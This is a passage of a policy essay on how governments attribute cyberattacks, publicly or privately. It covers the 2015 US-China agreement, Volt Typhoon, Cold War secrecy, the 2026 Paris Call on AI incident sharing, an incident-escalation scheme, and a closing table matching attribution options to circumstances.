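The private talks between the United States and China in 2015 are the best-known case. Barack Obama had created a programme to sanction hackers that April, and by August newspapers were reporting that he might use it against Chinese companies. Late that month his national security adviser, Susan Rice, visited China. According to Cybersecurity Caucus' *U.S. threat of sanctions against Chinese firms leads to cybersecurity agreement* (2015), a repost of a press report, she warned that the United States would sanction at least 25 Chinese companies if Beijing did not take hacking more seriously.

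Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior security officials, to Washington. Meng met the heads of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security between 9 and 12 September. The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) describes his meeting with Rice as "a frank and open exchange". Fortune (2015) reported that Washington had put off the sanctions to avoid overshadowing Xi's visit.

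On 25 September the two presidents announced their agreement not to steal trade secrets to help their own companies. Two months later the G20 adopted almost the same wording. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, thinks the G20 would not have done so without that agreement. China made similar promises to Australia, Britain and Canada.

Rice's warning was private, but it followed two years of public accusations and press reports of coming sanctions, so nobody can say how well it would have worked alone. It is also uncertain how much the agreement changed. The security company FireEye counted 60 network break-ins in February 2013 by the China-based groups it tracked, and fewer than ten in May 2016. Much of that fall came before the agreement, and Segal and Laskai suggest that a reorganisation of the Chinese military's hackers contributed as much to it as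 American pressure did.

By late 2018 a senior NSA official had said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. Segal and Laskai think Beijing may have always meant to move the work to more skilled hackers who were harder to catch, or may have stopped seeing any benefit in restraint once Trump started a trade war. Burke adds that Xi may have regarded the promise as a personal one to Obama. A private bargain is easier to reach when both sides can interpret it as they like, but it is also easier to abandon. The two leaders had never defined the line between commercial theft and spying for national security, so Beijing could claim that stealing technology with military uses was allowed.

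### Volt Typhoon and the meeting in Geneva

The United States responded to Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into American infrastructure, with both public exposure and private talks. In May 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in describing the group's methods and blaming China. In February 2024 American agencies warned that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure if a crisis broke out. Beijing publicly denied the accusations.

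At a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025. Their remarks were indirect, but the Americans understood them as a tacit admission and a warning.

The closed meeting gave Washington an account of why China was carrying out the intrusions, which public accusations had not done. But the meeting did not end the intrusions, and China's remarks may have been meant to frighten the Americans. Such talks can also become public quickly. Newspapers reported this conversation within about four months.

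### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

Sometimes the victim wants secrecy as much as the attacker does. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2016) and *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson studied how great powers hid their part in each other's wars. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American officials knew this, partly from intercepted radio traffic, but did not tell the public. Paul Nitze, then a senior State Department official, later explained that Americans would have expected their government to do something about it, and it did not want a wider war with the Soviet Union.

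Carson argues that both governments were protecting themselves from hawks at home. As long as neither acknowledged the fighting, neither had to answer demands to escalate. Otto and Spaniel's model predicts the same kind of collusion when a victim keeps a determined rival's secret. Egloff and Smeets cite Carson's work as evidence that governments can limit escalation by refusing to acknowledge what they know.

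Nitze's explanation is unusually direct evidence that officials fear public knowledge of an attack will push them to escalate. But it comes from a war in which people were dying, so the danger was much greater than after the theft of a database. Such a secret is also harder to keep now. In 1951 only governments could listen to the pilots' radios, whereas security companies, AI companies and journalists can all discover a cyberattack.

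### Objections to keeping quiet

A government that keeps its suspicions secret can look worse if they leak. Unnamed officials told the *New York Times* in December 2026 that hackers tied to China were probably behind intrusions that the FBI had declined to attribute. A leaked suspicion can anger voters as an official accusation would, and also make them wonder what else ministers are hiding. However, a leak creates no audience cost by itself, because it doesn't contain a promise from the leader. Egloff and Smeets advise governments to prepare for leaks, because press attention can quickly narrow their choices.

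Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, objected in 2015 that silence weakens deterrence. During the Cold War, spies risked arrest or expulsion, whereas a hacker in China or Russia risks nothing personally. If governments also stop accusing hackers in public, there is no embarrassment either. Senator Susan Collins saw deterrent value in showing that the United States knew who had attacked it.

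A private warning shows the attacker the same thing as a public accusation, but it can't deter other states because they don't hear it. However, the evidence that public blame deters anyone is weak. The groups in the Columbia study came back after they were exposed. Russia ignored Obama's private warnings in 2016, and it kept hacking after later public accusations. Judging by these cases, a government loses less deterrence by staying quiet than Knake feared.

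The damage that silence does to norms is harder to dismiss. Egloff and Smeets warn that when a government tolerates an activity for a long time, other states can take that as acceptance. A government can state a rule without accusing anyone of breaking it, as the United States and China did in 2015. But once Beijing seemed to be breaking that rule, American officials had to say so publicly, or the promise would have meant very little.

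Victims may also need to know who attacked them. Someone whose personnel file is in a criminal's hands should watch her bank account, but if a foreign intelligence service has it, she should be wary of strangers offering consulting work, as the fake firms of June 2026 did. A government can warn people about recruitment without naming the country, though the warning will be vaguer. Technical advice on protecting a network loses much less when the country is left out.

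The last objection is that secrecy lets a government hide its failures. Ministers who say only that a "sophisticated actor" broke in are asking the public to assume that nobody could have stopped it. One expert called the personnel records theft "more shame on us than anything else". But an accusation can also distract from weak defences, as Egan's clients hoped it would. A government could reduce this problem by briefing a parliamentary committee in secret and setting a date to reconsider what to publish. That would let someone outside the government check whether it was protecting intelligence sources or its own reputation.

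### Channels for private blame

A government that wants to warn a rival privately needs a contact there who will respond. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use a secure line between the White House and the Kremlin, and their existing nuclear communications link, for serious cyber incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) on Xi's visit describes a similar arrangement with China. The two countries promised to promptly answer requests for help with malicious activity from each other's territory, hold ministerial meetings twice a year, and set up a hotline for problems in handling the requests.

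One of the Chinese bodies taking part in the talks was the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations, so it would have been investigating itself. But if the purpose is to deliver a warning, the ministry is the right recipient. The larger weakness is that either side can stop answering. The ministerial meetings were held three times under Obama, and the Trump administration then replaced them with a new dialogue that met on cyber issues only once. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

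Allies can share suspicions more easily. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, governments and companies committed to information sharing and early warning systems for AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among governments, among companies, and between the two.

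Such an alert could carry a private attribution. An AI company could tell Britain and Canada which account an attacker had used, and each government could compare the account with its own evidence, without a public statement. But the declaration doesn't mention attribution, and its signatories promise only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help, with no deadline for reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China and Russia did not sign, so victims of an attack could not use it to contact any of the main suspects.

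Governments also need to agree which incidents are worth an alert. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for sorting incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard", and tests them against the state of regulation in April 2026. Here, "escalate" means to refer an incident for international coordination, not to retaliate.

Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident. If so, they place a few kinds of event, such as a developer losing control of a model, directly in the highest category even if no harm has yet occurred. For other incidents, they consider how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones. The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and rated both the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese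 state group and a cluster of Russian influence operations "escalate".

The researchers left the attacker's intentions out of their scheme. They argue that investigators can rarely determine intent early on and that it doesn't affect whether countries need to coordinate. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. A government that doesn't want to accuse anyone could therefore use the scheme to ask for help within hours and leave the question of blame until months later.

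The scheme might help with attacks like those of autumn 2026. If the European, British and Canadian cases shared a technical cause, such as the same hacking tool, they could count as one cluster and together might justify coordination that each alone would not. But the first step requires some confidence that AI was involved, and victims have often had to infer this. The scheme also relies heavily on reports from AI developers, who see the most and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least reason to report what they see. No government has yet had to use the criteria in a real emergency.

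### Choosing an option

The table matches the options to three things a government can judge for itself: how sure it is, how much harm the attack did, and what it has already promised. The matches are inferences from the cases and theories above, and no study has tested them as a set.

| How sure is the government? | Harm | Earlier commitment | Option that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure who did it | Any | None, or vague | Announce the attack and its methods; blame nobody |
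| Sure of the group, less sure of its sponsor | Other organisations still at risk | None | Name the group |
| Sure of the state | Stolen government secrets | None | Warn the rival privately |
| Sure of the state and the individuals, with evidence for a court | Theft from companies | None, or vague | Indictment |
| Sure of the state | Disruption or election interference that continued after a private warning | Vague promise of consequences | Joint attribution, with sanctions ready |
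| Sure of the state | Deaths or major destruction | Specific threat, or a promise to an ally | Settle the response with allies, warn the rival, then name it together |

A government may have to move down the table as it learns more or as a private warning fails. Moving back up is much harder, because it can't take back a name it has published. Egloff and Smeets note that a rival may see a public accusation as an escalation if the government had complained only in private before. That is a reason to warn the rival about the next step before taking it.

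None of the options in the table works well for a government that has made a specific public threat and is only fairly sure who carried out the attack that triggered it. If it is 64 per cent sure and names the rival, voters will expect it to carry out the threat against a state that may be innocent. If it stays silent and the suspicion leaks, it will seem to be avoiding its promise. A prime minister can best limit this problem when she first makes the threat, by saying that she will act only on strong evidence and in her own time.
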